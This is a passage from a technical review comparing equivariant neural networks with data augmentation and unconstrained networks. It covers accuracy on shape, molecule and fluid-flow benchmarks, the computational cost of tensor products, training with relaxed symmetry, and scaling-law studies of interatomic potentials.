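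Augmentation can also increase error when there are more features than samples, as is common in deep learning. One of Lawrence and colleagues' simulations has 100 samples and 500 features, of which 200 are invariant. The inputs vary strongly along 50 patterns, each combining an invariant feature with a non-invariant one, and only weakly otherwise. As that weak variation approaches zero, their formulas give an expected error of 1.25σ² without augmentation and 2σ² with it.

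In this limit both fits recover the signal from the strong patterns, so they differ only in how they handle noise. With more features than samples, a fit without regularisation reproduces the noise in the training labels as well as the signal. This does less damage when the fit can spread the noise over many weak features, and augmentation leaves fewer such features. With symmetric data, augmentation has the same disadvantage, but it also helps the fit capture more of the signal, which can outweigh the extra noise.

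### Shapes and molecules

Lawrence and colleagues' experiments on ModelNet40 show how much accuracy a network can lose by ignoring orientation. A transformer trained without augmentation classified 78.1% of the unrotated test shapes correctly. Training with augmentation lowered this to 62.0%, and an equivariant network reached 60.1%. But on randomly rotated shapes, the transformer trained without augmentation classified only 16.9% correctly. The loss from ignoring orientation was much smaller on MNIST, where accuracy was 98.8% without augmentation, 97.6% with it and 98.0% with built-in symmetry.

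The molecules were also strongly aligned, but they gave a different result. On unrotated QM9 test molecules, the error in the magnitude of the dipole moment was 0.275 debye without augmentation, 0.245 with it and 0.131 for an equivariant network. For heat capacity, augmentation made little difference, while the equivariant network's error was about a quarter lower. On QM7b, a set of 7,211 small molecules, augmentation roughly halved the error in the dipole vector, and built-in symmetry reduced it further.

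In QM9 the orientation reveals little about the label, so a symmetric method loses little by ignoring it. But this doesn't explain why symmetry helps when the training and test molecules have the same alignment. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that small groups of atoms inside an aligned molecule still point in many directions. When they cut the QM9 molecules into local neighbourhoods, the classifier's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. An ordinary network may therefore have to learn the same chemical group in many orientations even though the molecules are aligned.

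But local symmetry can't be the whole explanation. On ModelNet40, the classifier's accuracy was only 55.6% for patches of ten neighbouring points, so small patches there are even closer to symmetric than those in QM9. Yet symmetric methods did much worse on ModelNet40, presumably because the orientation of the whole object is useful for recognising it.

### Cars and arteries

*Symmetry in the Wild* (Rygiel, Suk and colleagues, 2026) compares augmentation with built-in symmetry on simulations of air flowing around cars and blood flowing through arteries. The ordinary network, AB-UPT, is a transformer with 7 million parameters. AB-GATr, which has 1.6 million parameters, adapts the same design to be equivariant to rotations, reflections and translations. The table gives the median relative error, in per cent, on test cases in their original orientation. Wall shear stress is the friction of the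 blood against the artery wall.

| Data (training cases) | Quantity | AB-UPT | AB-UPT with augmentation | AB-GATr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (789) | Pressure | 5.30 | 6.23 | 6.31 |
| Cars (789) | Velocity | 1.31 | 2.38 | 2.19 |
| Coronary arteries (1,600) | Velocity | 2.02 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| Coronary arteries (1,600) | Wall shear stress | 8.27 | 7.46 | 6.87 |
| Brain aneurysms (8,495) | Velocity | 25.5 | 13.0 | 10.9 |
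| Aortic aneurysms (90) | Velocity | 57.5 | 46.1 | 39.0 |
| Aortic aneurysms (90) | Wall shear stress | 71.5 | 44.6 | 38.4 |

The cars all face the same way, as in a wind tunnel, and Lawrence and colleagues' classifier test gives about 99% on them. AB-UPT without augmentation made the smallest errors, but its errors rose above 100% on randomly rotated test cars. The other two networks did about as well as before. AB-GATr outperformed augmentation in every row of the table except pressure on the cars, where augmentation was slightly better, although Rygiel and colleagues write that AB-GATr outperforms it on all their benchmarks.

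AB-GATr was also at a disadvantage on the cars because it received only the coordinates of points on and around each car. It had to infer the wind direction from the car's shape, while AB-UPT could learn that the wind always blows along the same axis. An equivariant network could take the wind direction as an extra input, as equivariant jet taggers take the beam direction, but Rygiel and colleagues did not test this.

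Augmentation need not cover all rotations. Training AB-UPT on cars turned by up to 5 degrees raised its pressure error on unrotated cars only from 5.30% to 5.49%. On test cars turned by up to 5 degrees, its error was 5.54%, compared with 16.5% for the network trained without rotations. But when the test rotations went up to 15 degrees, the error of the network trained on rotations of up to 5 degrees reached 12.4%. Wider training rotations made the network more robust to rotation but gradually less accurate on unrotated cars.

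Lawrence and colleagues tried choosing the rotations automatically, by allowing only those that their classifier rated as likely to occur in the original data. With 1,000 MNIST images, this did nearly as well as the better of full augmentation and no augmentation, whether the dataset was upright, fully rotated or partly rotated.

On the arteries, augmentation improved every prediction, even in the original orientation, and built-in symmetry improved it further. Augmentation can still help when the data are already symmetric, as with the brain aneurysms. The classifier test gives only 61% on them, and AB-UPT without augmentation did about equally well on original and rotated cases, but augmentation still halved its error. The dataset contains many orientations, but each shape appears in only one, and all the shapes come from the anatomies of just 400 patients.

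The methods had the same training cases but not the same amount of computation. On the brain aneurysms, AB-GATr took about 51 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 17 for AB-UPT. On the artery datasets, Rygiel and colleagues trained AB-UPT for the same number of epochs with augmentation as without it. More epochs might have narrowed the gap, since augmentation produces new rotations on each pass.

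Aligning the data in advance is another option. In an earlier experiment on arteries, *Geometric Algebra Transformer* (2023) turned them all to face the same direction, which reduced an ordinary transformer's error from 10.5 to 6.0, close to the equivariant network's 5.5.

### Fair comparisons and upright photographs

When all the data share one orientation, comparing an equivariant network only with an ordinary one trained without augmentation can't separate the value of symmetry from the value of the orientation cue. On ModelNet40, the equivariant network was 18 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network trained without augmentation, but only 2 points less accurate than the one trained with it. Most of the 18-point gap therefore reflects the loss of the orientation cue. For the velocity of air around cars, AB-GATr's error was 67% higher than that of AB-UPT trained without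 augmentation, but 8% lower than that of AB-UPT trained with it.

Testing only on randomly rotated data can mislead in the opposite way, by making a network trained without augmentation look useless even if its users would never rotate an input. A comparison should therefore include ordinary networks trained with and without augmentation, and test them in the orientations that will occur in use.

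Photographs usually favour one orientation because most people hold the camera upright. The sky is usually at the top, and a classifier that ignores orientation can't use this. Even so, Esteves (2020) notes in *Learning Equivariant Representations* that equivariant networks had also improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of upright photographs. Esteves's explanation is that corners and other small features appear in any orientation even when the whole photograph is upright, so an ordinary network may have to learn a separate detector for each orientation. A designer can keep both advantages by making the early layers equivariant and letting the final layers use the orientation of the whole image.

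## What built-in equivariance costs in computation and training

On the brain aneurysm data, AB-GATr took about three times as long to train as AB-UPT, despite being much smaller. Equivariant networks usually do more arithmetic per parameter, and GPUs tend to run that arithmetic inefficiently. Some equivariant networks are also harder to train, so each step lowers the loss by less.

### Combining features of different orders

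For each atom, a network with tensor order 2 stores a scalar, a vector and an order-2 tensor, a total of 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 numbers. Each such set is called a channel, and the network often keeps 64 or 128 channels per atom. With tensor order L, each channel has (L + 1)² numbers. In a message-passing layer, each atom combines its neighbours' features with the directions to those neighbours.

The work comes from combining features. For example, the components of two vectors have nine products, which regroup into a scalar (the dot product), a vector (the cross product) and an order-2 tensor with five components. More generally, features of orders a and b combine into every order from |a − b| to a + b. This operation is called the tensor product, and the fixed numbers used for the regrouping are the Clebsch–Gordan coefficients. Each allowed combination of orders, called a "path", can have its own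 learned weight, as *EquiformerV2* (2023) explains.

Raising the tensor order L adds paths and makes each path larger. The number of paths grows as L³, and so does each path's table of coefficients, which has an entry for every triple of components. The full tensor product therefore takes on the order of L⁶ operations (Passaro and Zitnick, 2023, *Reducing SO(3) Convolutions to SO(2) for Efficient Equivariant GNNs*). Most entries are zero, and code that skips them reduces the growth to L⁵. But the network has to repeat the calculation for every channel and every pair of neighbouring atoms, so most designers stopped at order 1 or 2.

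### Aligning each pair of atoms with an axis

Passaro and Zitnick's method, eSCN, gets the same result with far less work:

1. Rotate the neighbour's features so that the line between the two atoms, called the edge, points along a fixed axis.
2. Combine the rotated features with the edge direction, which now has only one non-zero component per order.
3. Rotate the result back.

After the first step, the layer only has to respect rotations about the edge, so it can mix only components that complete the same number of cycles per turn about that axis. For tensor order 1, the scalar and the part of the vector along the edge can mix freely. The two perpendicular parts of the vector form a pair that the layer can only scale and turn about the edge. The network learns these small mixing matrices directly and no longer needs the Clebsch–Gordan coefficients. Passaro and Zitnick prove that the new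 weights correspond one-to-one to the old ones, so the layer can represent exactly the same functions.

The computation now grows as L³. The table shows the count for one channel and one edge. The third column includes the zero entries, and the last includes both rotations.

| Tensor order | Paths | Coefficients in the full product | Multiplications after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 100 | 28 |
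| 2 | 19 | 1,225 | 99 |
| 3 | 44 | 7,056 | 240 |
| 6 | 231 | 207,025 | 1,323 |

In a test of two mathematically identical networks, the aligned version needed about a tenth of the other's training time and memory at the higher orders. The eSEN and UMA potentials use the alignment method.

Alignment made it practical to measure the benefit of higher tensor orders. On two million structures of molecules on catalyst surfaces, raising the order from 2 to 6 reduced eSCN's force error by 20%, while training speed fell from 9.7 to 6.8 structures per second per processor. Order 8 slowed training to 4.4 without reducing the force error further. GemNet-OC, which uses only rotation-invariant quantities, processed 18.3 structures per second, with a force error about 21% higher than eSCN's at order 6.

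Passaro and Zitnick also saved computation by accepting slightly inexact equivariance. They apply their nonlinearity at a grid of points on a sphere, and the grid they chose leaves an error of about 1.5% between messages computed in different orientations. A finer grid reduced this error but didn't improve the predicted energies or forces.

### Why counting operations misleads

A graphics processor can calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory, so it works best when it uses each number many times. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about two billion operations on three million numbers. The dot product of two three-dimensional vectors takes five operations on seven numbers, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. Attention and dense layers consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, while tensor products consist of many small operations.

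In *E3J*, Peltre, Picard and colleagues (2026) measured this on Nvidia's H100 processor. Their tensor-product code moved data at 81% of the memory's maximum rate, and they conclude that arithmetic is not the bottleneck for orders up to 3. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* reports that the running time of a fast exact method grows only as L² at the orders used in practice, although the number of operations grows as L³. Nominal FLOPs therefore underestimate the cost of an equivariant layer but overestimate how fast it grows with L.

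Parameter counts are also misleading because an equivariant layer uses many of its weights more than once. Suppose a layer has 128 channels for each tensor order from 0 to 2, or 1,152 numbers per atom. An equivariant linear layer uses one 128-by-128 matrix for each order and applies it to every component of that order. It has about 49,000 weights and does about 147,000 multiplications per atom, an average of three per weight. A dense layer on the same 1,152 numbers has 1.3 million weights and does one multiplication per weight. The equivariant layer therefore does three times as much arithmetic as a dense layer with the same number of weights, but a ninth as much as a dense layer of the same width.

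Comparisons between equivariant graph networks and transformers also mix the effect of equivariance with the effect of sparse message passing. Joshi points out that, for molecules of typical size, passing messages only between nearby atoms is slower on current processors than dense attention. An unconstrained graph network has the same disadvantage.

### How much of the slowdown is software

Published slowdowns vary widely. Shen and colleagues cite reports that equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower, but attribute this partly to less optimised code. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) reports that its unconstrained models trained up to 2.5 times faster and made predictions up to 10 times faster than equivariant ones.

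Since then, programmers have written dedicated routines, called kernels, for the tensor product. *An Efficient Sparse Kernel Generator for O(3)-Equivariant Deep Networks* (2025) introduced OpenEquivariance, which achieved a median speed-up of 5.9 times over the widely used e3nn library in single precision, mostly on A100 processors. In September 2026, Peltre and colleagues compared several libraries by running the same MACE potential on about 1,500 atoms, mostly water, on one H100. The libraries compute numerically equivalent results, so the differences in speed come from the code.

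| Library | Milliseconds per simulation step | Nanoseconds simulated per day |
|---|---|---|
| e3nn | 68.3 | 1.3 |
| OpenEquivariance | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| cuEquivariance (Nvidia) | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| e3j | 4.9 | 17.6 |

Peltre and colleagues found that the fastest library they tested is 14 times as fast as e3nn, a difference as large as many of the slowdowns that critics attribute to equivariance. Adding up messages as they are computed, instead of storing them all, also saves memory, and it raised the largest system that fits on one H100 from about 13,000 atoms to 64,000. But they tested no unconstrained network, so their results don't show how much of the gap between equivariant and unconstrained networks remains.

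Well-tuned code can run faster than code that uses a better algorithm. Up to order 3, tuned kernels for the full tensor product ran four to six times as fast as an aligned version written in ordinary JAX, a general-purpose programming framework. The aligned version became faster only at order 4 or 5, though it was less heavily tuned.

Better code can't remove all of the overhead. A channel of tensor order 2 has nine numbers to move through memory, compared with one for a scalar channel, and its nonlinearities have to respect rotation. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* concludes that there is no evidence that the overhead of tensor products requires giving up exact symmetry, but acknowledges that there may be other reasons to do so, such as easier training.

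### Relaxing the symmetry during training

Even when the symmetry of a problem is exact, enforcing it from the first training step may not give the best equivariant network. Pertigkiozoglou, Chatzipantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation*, replace each equivariant linear layer f(x) with

f(x) + θWx,

where W is a matrix free of any symmetry constraint. The factor θ rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of training and falls back to 0 during the second. Two penalties keep the extra term small and nearly equivariant. At the end the term disappears, leaving a network with its original size and exact symmetry. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues report that this improved several equivariant architectures.

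The extra matrices add a lot of computation to training. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, found a way to break the symmetry temporarily with less computation. They add to the input a signal that does not rotate with the object, such as the same fixed vector for every point, and shrink it to zero during training. They compared the methods on VN-PointNet, an equivariant network that classifies the ModelNet40 shapes, using random rotations in both training and testing. The times are for one RTX A6000 processor.

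| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Parameters in training (millions) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact symmetry throughout | 67.5 | 2.0 | 27.6 |
| Extra matrices | 74.0 | 9.0 | 97.6 |
| Added signal | 79.6 | 2.0 | 27.9 |

This is a large improvement with almost no downside, but VN-PointNet is a weak network. VN-DGCNN, a stronger one, reached 88.3% with exact symmetry throughout and between 88.2% and 88.6% with relaxation. When Michaeli and colleagues predicted the motion of charged particles, the added signal reduced the error by about 5%, not much more than the variation between runs. Relaxation thus seems to help networks that train badly more than those that train well.

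Two follow-ups try to automate the choice of how far to relax the equivariance constraint. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks* (2025) treats symmetry as a constraint that training tightens or loosens automatically. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) learns how much to relax each layer, because the best layers to relax differ between networks and tasks.

### Why relaxation might help

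Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues conjecture that exact symmetry leaves training too few routes to a good solution. For example, a linear layer that maps vectors in the plane to vectors in the plane and respects both rotations and reflections can only multiply every vector by the same number. If that number is −1 and should be 1, gradual training has to take it through 0, where the layer destroys all the information in its input. An unconstrained matrix can instead get from −1 to 1 by gradually rotating the vectors through half a circle, without shrinking them. It satisfies the constraint again at the end of the rotation.

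Temporarily relaxing the equivariance constraint helps only if a better equivariant solution exists. In the earlier example with a single squared unit, training with free weights reached a lower loss than training with tied weights, but making the weights equal again would bring back the higher loss. Nordenfors and Flinth show that a solution can be stable under the constraint and unstable without it. This explains how a relaxed network can leave such a solution, but doesn't guarantee that it will reach a better equivariant one.

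The choice of hidden features may matter more for training than the symmetry itself. Designers fix in advance how each hidden feature transforms, and a poor choice may keep training from reaching a good solution. In the small permutation-symmetric networks studied in *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025), relaxing the equivariance constraint can lead to hidden features that transform differently from those the designer chose. If the choice of features is the problem, the remedy may be a better equivariant architecture.

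*Effect of equivariance on training dynamics* (Canez, Midavaine and colleagues, 2024) examined the shape of the loss around networks trained on simulated smoke that behaves the same way in four directions, and on turbulence that is statistically the same in all directions. On both, networks with relaxed symmetry did better than exactly equivariant ones and ended in flatter regions of the loss, which often go with better performance on new data. However, these networks had extra weights and stayed relaxed after training, so their advantage could come from easier training or from greater capacity. Flatness at the end of training also doesn't show what path the network took to get there.

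### Cheaper ways to build in a symmetry

Built-in symmetry can also save computation. Suppose an image network has 100 features per patch, arranged in 50 pairs that swap when the image is mirrored. The sum of each pair stays the same under mirroring, while the difference changes sign. An equivariant linear layer can't turn sums into differences or the reverse, so it needs two 50-by-50 matrices instead of one 100-by-100 matrix. That halves both the weights and the multiplications, and the smaller matrices are still dense, so processors can multiply them efficiently. For the eight rotations and reflections of a square, the same regrouping reduces the multiplications to 3/16 of the original number.

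Bökman and colleagues used savings of this kind in vision transformers in 2025. Platonic Transformers build in the rotation groups of the Platonic solids for three-dimensional data, but must still learn to handle orientations between the ones those groups cover.

Canonicalisation covers all rotations and leaves the main network unconstrained. It computes a rotation c(x) from the input, turns the input to a standard pose, runs an ordinary network f on it and turns the output back:

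F(x) = c(x) f(c(x)⁻¹x).

If the computed rotation transforms with the input, so that c(gx) = g c(x), then x and gx have the same standard pose, and F(gx) = g F(x). The network runs once per prediction, whereas test-time averaging runs it many times. LLoCa, the method for particle jets, works this way with a separate frame for each particle. eSCN similarly aligns each edge, but leaves rotations about the edge for the layer to handle.

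The weakness of canonicalisation is that a small change in the input can make the standard pose jump. Suppose the rule turns a flat molecule until the atom farthest from the centre lies on the x-axis. If two atoms at right angles are 1.001 and 1.000 ångströms from the centre, moving the second outwards by 0.002 ångströms makes it the farthest and turns the standard pose by 90 degrees. Unless the network has learned the symmetry, its predicted forces jump too, even though the molecule has hardly changed. Averaging over several poses or choosing the frame more smoothly can reduce the problem, but this takes more computation or a more complicated rule.

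### The penalty and the efficiency gap

Shen and colleagues suggest a test for choosing between an unconstrained network and an equivariant one. The unconstrained network has a higher loss because its symmetry is imperfect. The equivariant network trains less efficiently, since it completes fewer training steps per second and may make less progress per step. For a fixed number of GPU-hours, the unconstrained network is better if its imperfect symmetry raises the loss by less than the equivariant network's inefficiency does.

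They argue that this explains which symmetries people usually build in. A transformer is equivariant to permutations if it leaves out the signals that mark the order of its inputs. The efficiency gap is close to zero, so almost everyone builds this symmetry in. Guaranteeing rotation-invariant outputs such as energies also takes little computation, because distances and angles are informative and quick to compute. The dispute is mainly about equivariant outputs such as forces, where the gap can be large.

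A simple formula shows how sensitive the choice is. Let r be the equivariant model's loss divided by the unconstrained model's after the same number of training steps, and let each equivariant step take k times as long. If both losses fall as the power γ of the number of steps, the unconstrained model wins on GPU-hours when

r · k^γ > 1.

Suppose γ is 0.25 and symmetry error makes up 2% of the unconstrained model's loss. If built-in symmetry only removed that error, r would be 0.98, and the unconstrained model would do better if equivariant steps took at least 9% longer. But if built-in symmetry also helps the network learn the rest of the task, r could be much lower. With r = 0.5, the equivariant model would do better unless its steps took more than 16 times as long. If the constraint makes training harder and r is 1.1, the unconstrained model does better even at equal speed.

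Faster kernels lower k, and relaxing the equivariance constraint during training may lower r. The formula assumes that both models' losses fall with the same exponent. If the equivariant model's exponent is larger, r keeps shrinking as training continues, so an equivariant model that performs worse on a small budget can perform better on a large one.

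## How loss falls with data and compute in the two kinds of model

Whether an equivariant model's built-in symmetry makes up for its slower training steps depends on how each kind of model's loss falls as the budget grows. Two groups trained both kinds of model at many sizes and budgets and fitted curves to the losses. Brehmer and colleagues found the two losses fall at about the same rate, with the equivariant model ahead by a factor of about two. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the equivariant models' losses fall faster, so their lead keeps growing.

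### From a scaling law to the best use of a budget

Both studies describe the loss by the same formula:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the network processes in training. A token is one element of the input, such as an atom. The first term is the loss that remains because the network is too small, and the second is the loss that remains because training is too short. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to many training runs. Scaling laws often include another constant for errors that no model can avoid, but both studies set it to zero.

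Training takes about C = ξND operations, where ξ is the number of FLOPs per parameter and token. With C fixed, a larger network has to train on fewer tokens. Making the network 1% larger lowers the first term by α per cent and raises the second by β per cent, so the loss is lowest when

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β.

Halving the loss along this optimum means halving both terms. That takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters and 2^(1/β) times the tokens, and the compute grows by the product of the two. The lowest loss for a given budget is therefore

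L = F/C^γ, with 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β.

If α and β are both 0.5, halving the loss takes four times the parameters, four times the tokens and sixteen times the compute, so γ is 0.25.

On a log-log plot, this curve is a straight line with slope −γ. Built-in symmetry can lower F, which moves the line down and keeps the ratio between the two models' losses constant, or raise γ, which makes the ratio grow with compute.

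### Colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. Each object's surface is a mesh of triangles. Each triangle is a token, and a scene has 5,470 tokens on average. The network receives the scene at two successive moments and predicts the position of every triangle's corners at the next. The task is hard because collisions change the motion almost instantly. The 400,000 simulated trajectories provided enough data to train without repeating examples.

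They compared a plain transformer with GATr, the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which is equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections. GATr's features include multivectors, sets of 16 numbers that can represent points, directions, planes and motions. They chose GATr because it otherwise closely resembles a transformer. Both networks also had other knowledge built in. Half of the attention heads could attend only within a single object, and the output layer moved each object as a rigid whole.

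A plain transformer needs 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, with two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass. GATr needs 61.2 because it uses many of its weights repeatedly. For example, an equivariant linear map from one multivector to another has only 9 free weights, but applying it takes as much arithmetic as multiplying by a 16-by-16 matrix.

For each compute budget between 10^16 and 10^19 nominal FLOPs, Brehmer and colleagues trained networks of several sizes, adjusting the length of training to fit the budget. The table gives the fitted exponents and the lowest loss. The best network sizes come from the same fits.

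| Network | α | β | Lowest loss | Best size at 10^18 FLOPs | Best size at 10^19 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0.909 | 0.379 | 1.03/C^0.268 | 950,000 parameters | 1.9 million |
| GATr | 0.348 | 0.734 | 0.14/C^0.236 | 90,000 parameters | 420,000 |

At 10^18 FLOPs, GATr's fitted loss is about half the plain transformer's, and the transformer would need about 12 times the compute to match it. The loss is a mean squared error, so the typical error in position differs by a factor of only about 1.4.

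GATr's advantage in actual training time is probably smaller. Nominal FLOPs completed per second varied by a factor of about 100 between runs and were higher for larger networks and for the plain transformer. If GATr ran at a tenth of the plain transformer's rate, most of its twelvefold advantage would disappear. The nominal count also includes only the linear layers and omits attention, which is a large part of the real computation for networks this small with thousands of tokens per scene.

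The two networks also differ in how best to divide extra compute between model size and training data. With ten times the compute, the plain transformer should be about twice as large and train on 5 times as many tokens, while GATr should be almost 5 times as large and train on twice as many. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that GATr needs few parameters to describe free fall, which multivectors represent naturally, but many more to predict collisions precisely. They also suggest that the plain transformer, as the more mature design, may have a better initialisation and so need fewer training steps, or that the networks' different widths and depths affect the trade-off.

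### Few examples or little compute

In a second set of experiments, Brehmer and colleagues fixed training compute at 10^18 FLOPs and varied the number of distinct training examples. The datasets ranged from 2 million tokens (roughly 370 examples), which the networks trained on many thousands of times, to 200 billion tokens, which they trained on once.

On the small datasets, the plain transformer fell far behind GATr without augmentation but matched it with augmentation. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and GATr kept its lead of about a factor of two.

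In a single pass over the data, every example is already new, so rotating it adds nothing. Augmentation therefore closed the gap between the networks caused by scarce data, but not the one caused by limited compute. On the smallest datasets, both networks probably had too few distinct scenes for GATr's more efficient training to matter.

### Where the fitted curves would cross

The plain transformer's fitted exponent is slightly larger, so its curve would eventually cross GATr's. Setting the two losses equal gives

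C^(0.268 − 0.236) = 1.03/0.14 ≈ 7.4,

which puts the crossing near 10^27 FLOPs. This might suggest that the plain transformer wins at a large enough scale, but the extrapolation carries no weight.

The largest run used 10^19 FLOPs, a hundred-millionth of the compute at which the two curves would cross. The 95% intervals for the exponents, 0.213 to 0.284 for the plain transformer and 0.212 to 0.267 for GATr, overlap almost completely. If the exponents are equal, the curves never cross, and if GATr's is larger, its lead grows. Rounding the exponents to three decimals is alone enough to make the compute at the crossing uncertain by a factor of about 50.

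The fits also assume an unlimited supply of fresh examples, but at 10^27 FLOPs the best plain transformer would process about two million times as many tokens as the dataset contains. The formula underestimates the loss of the largest GATr models within the tested range, so it may not be accurate for much larger ones.

### Forces on molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained message-passing networks as interatomic potentials on 34 million electrically neutral molecules from OpenMol, a collection of quantum-mechanical calculations. They made one pass over the data in training each network. The networks predicted each molecule's energy and, as a separate output, the forces on its atoms.

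The unconstrained network processes the relative positions of neighbouring atoms with ordinary neural network layers. EGNN carries vectors through its layers. GemNet-OC uses distances and angles, including angles defined by four atoms. eSEN carries tensors up to order 4 and aligns each pair of atoms with an axis to save computation.

| Network | α | β | γ | Reduction in loss from 100 times the compute |
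|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 | 1.9-fold |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 2.2-fold |
| GemNet-OC | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 3.2-fold |
| eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 | 6.4-fold |

The values of γ come from a direct fit to the best loss at each compute budget, and calculating γ from α and β gives similar values. The unconstrained network needs about 130 times as much compute to halve its loss, while eSEN needs less than 6 times as much. At 10^17 FLOPs, the fits give a loss of 0.48 for the unconstrained network and 0.11 for eSEN.

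Counting operations might understate how long equivariant networks take to train, because these networks use graphics processors less efficiently. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore also fitted the loss against GPU-hours, training every network on the same type of processor. The curves were again steeper for EGNN than for the unconstrained network, and steeper still for the networks with more detailed geometric features. This is stronger practical evidence for equivariance than the FLOP counts of Brehmer and colleagues, although faster software could still shift each curve.

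The difference between the unconstrained network and eSEN also persisted on a more varied set of about 4 million structures, which included biomolecules, electrolytes and metal complexes.

### Symmetry does not explain the whole difference

EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN are all equivariant to rotation by construction, but their compute exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. EGNN's exponent is only 0.031 higher than the unconstrained network's. Most of the improvement in the table therefore comes from something other than equivariance itself.

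The amount of geometric detail is a likely cause. Raising eSEN's tensor order from 2 to 4 increased its compute exponent, although the network is equivariant at either order. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar pattern in a test of the NequIP potential on water. NequIP's force error fell faster with more training data when it carried vectors or higher-order tensors than when it carried only scalars, even though the scalar version also has exact rotation symmetry.

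These results still favour equivariant designs in practice, because a network needs some way to handle detailed geometric features, and tensor features are one way to do it. But the results don't show that an unconstrained network has to scale poorly.

A simple theoretical estimate also suggests that symmetry alone should have a smaller effect. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, consider a network that approximates a smooth function by dividing its inputs into small regions. The error falls as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent inversely proportional to the number of input dimensions. A molecule of n atoms has 3n coordinates, of which three describe its position and three its orientation. Removing these six dimensions raises the exponent by a fraction 6/(3n − 6).

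For water this fraction is 2, so the exponent triples. But the molecules in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's dataset have about 27 atoms on average, so the predicted increase is only 8%. Their unconstrained network already does not use absolute position, so building in rotation symmetry would remove three more dimensions and raise the exponent by 4%. The measured α instead rises from 0.28 to 0.82.

The estimate may be too low if networks mainly learn about small groups of atoms. For a group of five atoms, removing the rotation would raise the exponent by a third, still far less than the near-tripling observed. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that the reduction in dimension seems too small to explain their results and call for a theory that can. They take this as a sign that symmetry does more than reduce dimension, but differences between the architectures could also explain the larger increase.

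### Three ways of supplying the symmetry without building it in

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tested whether augmentation, an added symmetry loss or test-time averaging could make the unconstrained network's curve steeper. None of the three noticeably changed the exponent.

The augmentation test used only 1% of the molecules, about 340,000, and trained for 100 epochs. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network followed its usual curve at first but later overfitted. With augmentation, it followed essentially the same curve as in a single pass over the full dataset, with an exponent of 0.14 and an F of 0.96 instead of 0.93. eSEN also kept its usual exponent, so its lead continued to grow.

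This agrees with Brehmer and colleagues' finding that augmentation can make repeated data nearly as useful as fresh data. But augmentation did not enable the unconstrained network to match eSEN, whereas it did enable the plain transformer to match GATr on small datasets. Data scarcity may explain the difference. With hundreds of thousands of molecules and only 100 epochs, eSEN still had plenty to learn from the data.

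The symmetry loss added the prediction errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule to the error on the original. In practice this is augmentation with several copies per step. It slightly raised the exponent for data, lowered the one for parameters and left the one for compute unchanged. Each step took six times as much computation, which would raise the loss at a fixed compute budget by about 29% if the extra copies gave no benefit.

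Ngo and Ravanbakhsh interpret the lower parameter exponent as a sign that larger networks benefit more from the symmetry loss. But in their formula, a lower exponent means the loss falls more slowly as the network grows. They tested only this version of a symmetry loss, with one weight, so other penalties might do better. An alternative based on very small rotations did not train stably.

The most direct test of how much the remaining asymmetry matters was to average the unconstrained network's predictions over rotations at test time. This lowered the loss only slightly at every size, and the gain levelled off by about 32 rotations. The exponent relating loss to parameter count did not change.

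### Why the two studies disagree

The exponents in the two studies are not directly comparable, partly because Brehmer and colleagues use squared errors in their loss, while the formula for Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's loss uses unsquared ones. Taking the square root of a loss halves its exponent, so Brehmer and colleagues' exponents for the typical error are about 0.13 for the plain transformer and 0.12 for GATr. The plain transformer's exponent is close to the 0.142 of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network, although this may be a coincidence. The two studies disagree more about how equivariant networks scale.

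The tasks also differ in what makes them difficult. Most of a falling object's motion is simple, and the difficulty is mostly in brief collisions. The forces on an atom depend on the detailed arrangement of its neighbours, so tensor features may help more as the required accuracy increases.

Even the same architecture can scale differently on different data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that network size and training data should grow at roughly the same rate. But they note that UMA's developers, who used the same eSEN architecture on a mixture of molecules and materials, found that network size should grow faster than data.

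Brehmer and colleagues came closer than Ngo and Ravanbakhsh to isolating the effect of symmetry. GATr and their plain transformer both use attention over the whole scene, and most of their other components correspond. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's comparison, the unconstrained network has 5 layers, GemNet-OC has 4, and EGNN and eSEN have 12. GemNet-OC also builds its graph from atoms up to 10 ångströms apart, while the others use a cutoff of 6.

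Their unconstrained network may perform worse than a better-tuned one would. They chose its depth and learning rate using versions with about a million parameters, where adding layers made the results worse. They then increased only its width, up to 79 million parameters, and adjusted the learning rate by a standard rule. If these settings became less suitable as the network grew, the measured loss curve would be flatter than the best achievable one.

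They also tried a plain transformer that received atomic coordinates directly, but its loss soon stopped falling. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, succeeded with a plain transformer on data from the same collection. They trained it first to predict energies and forces sorted into discrete bins, then the exact values. Curves fitted to networks with 5 to 90 million parameters accurately predicted the performance of one with 306 million.

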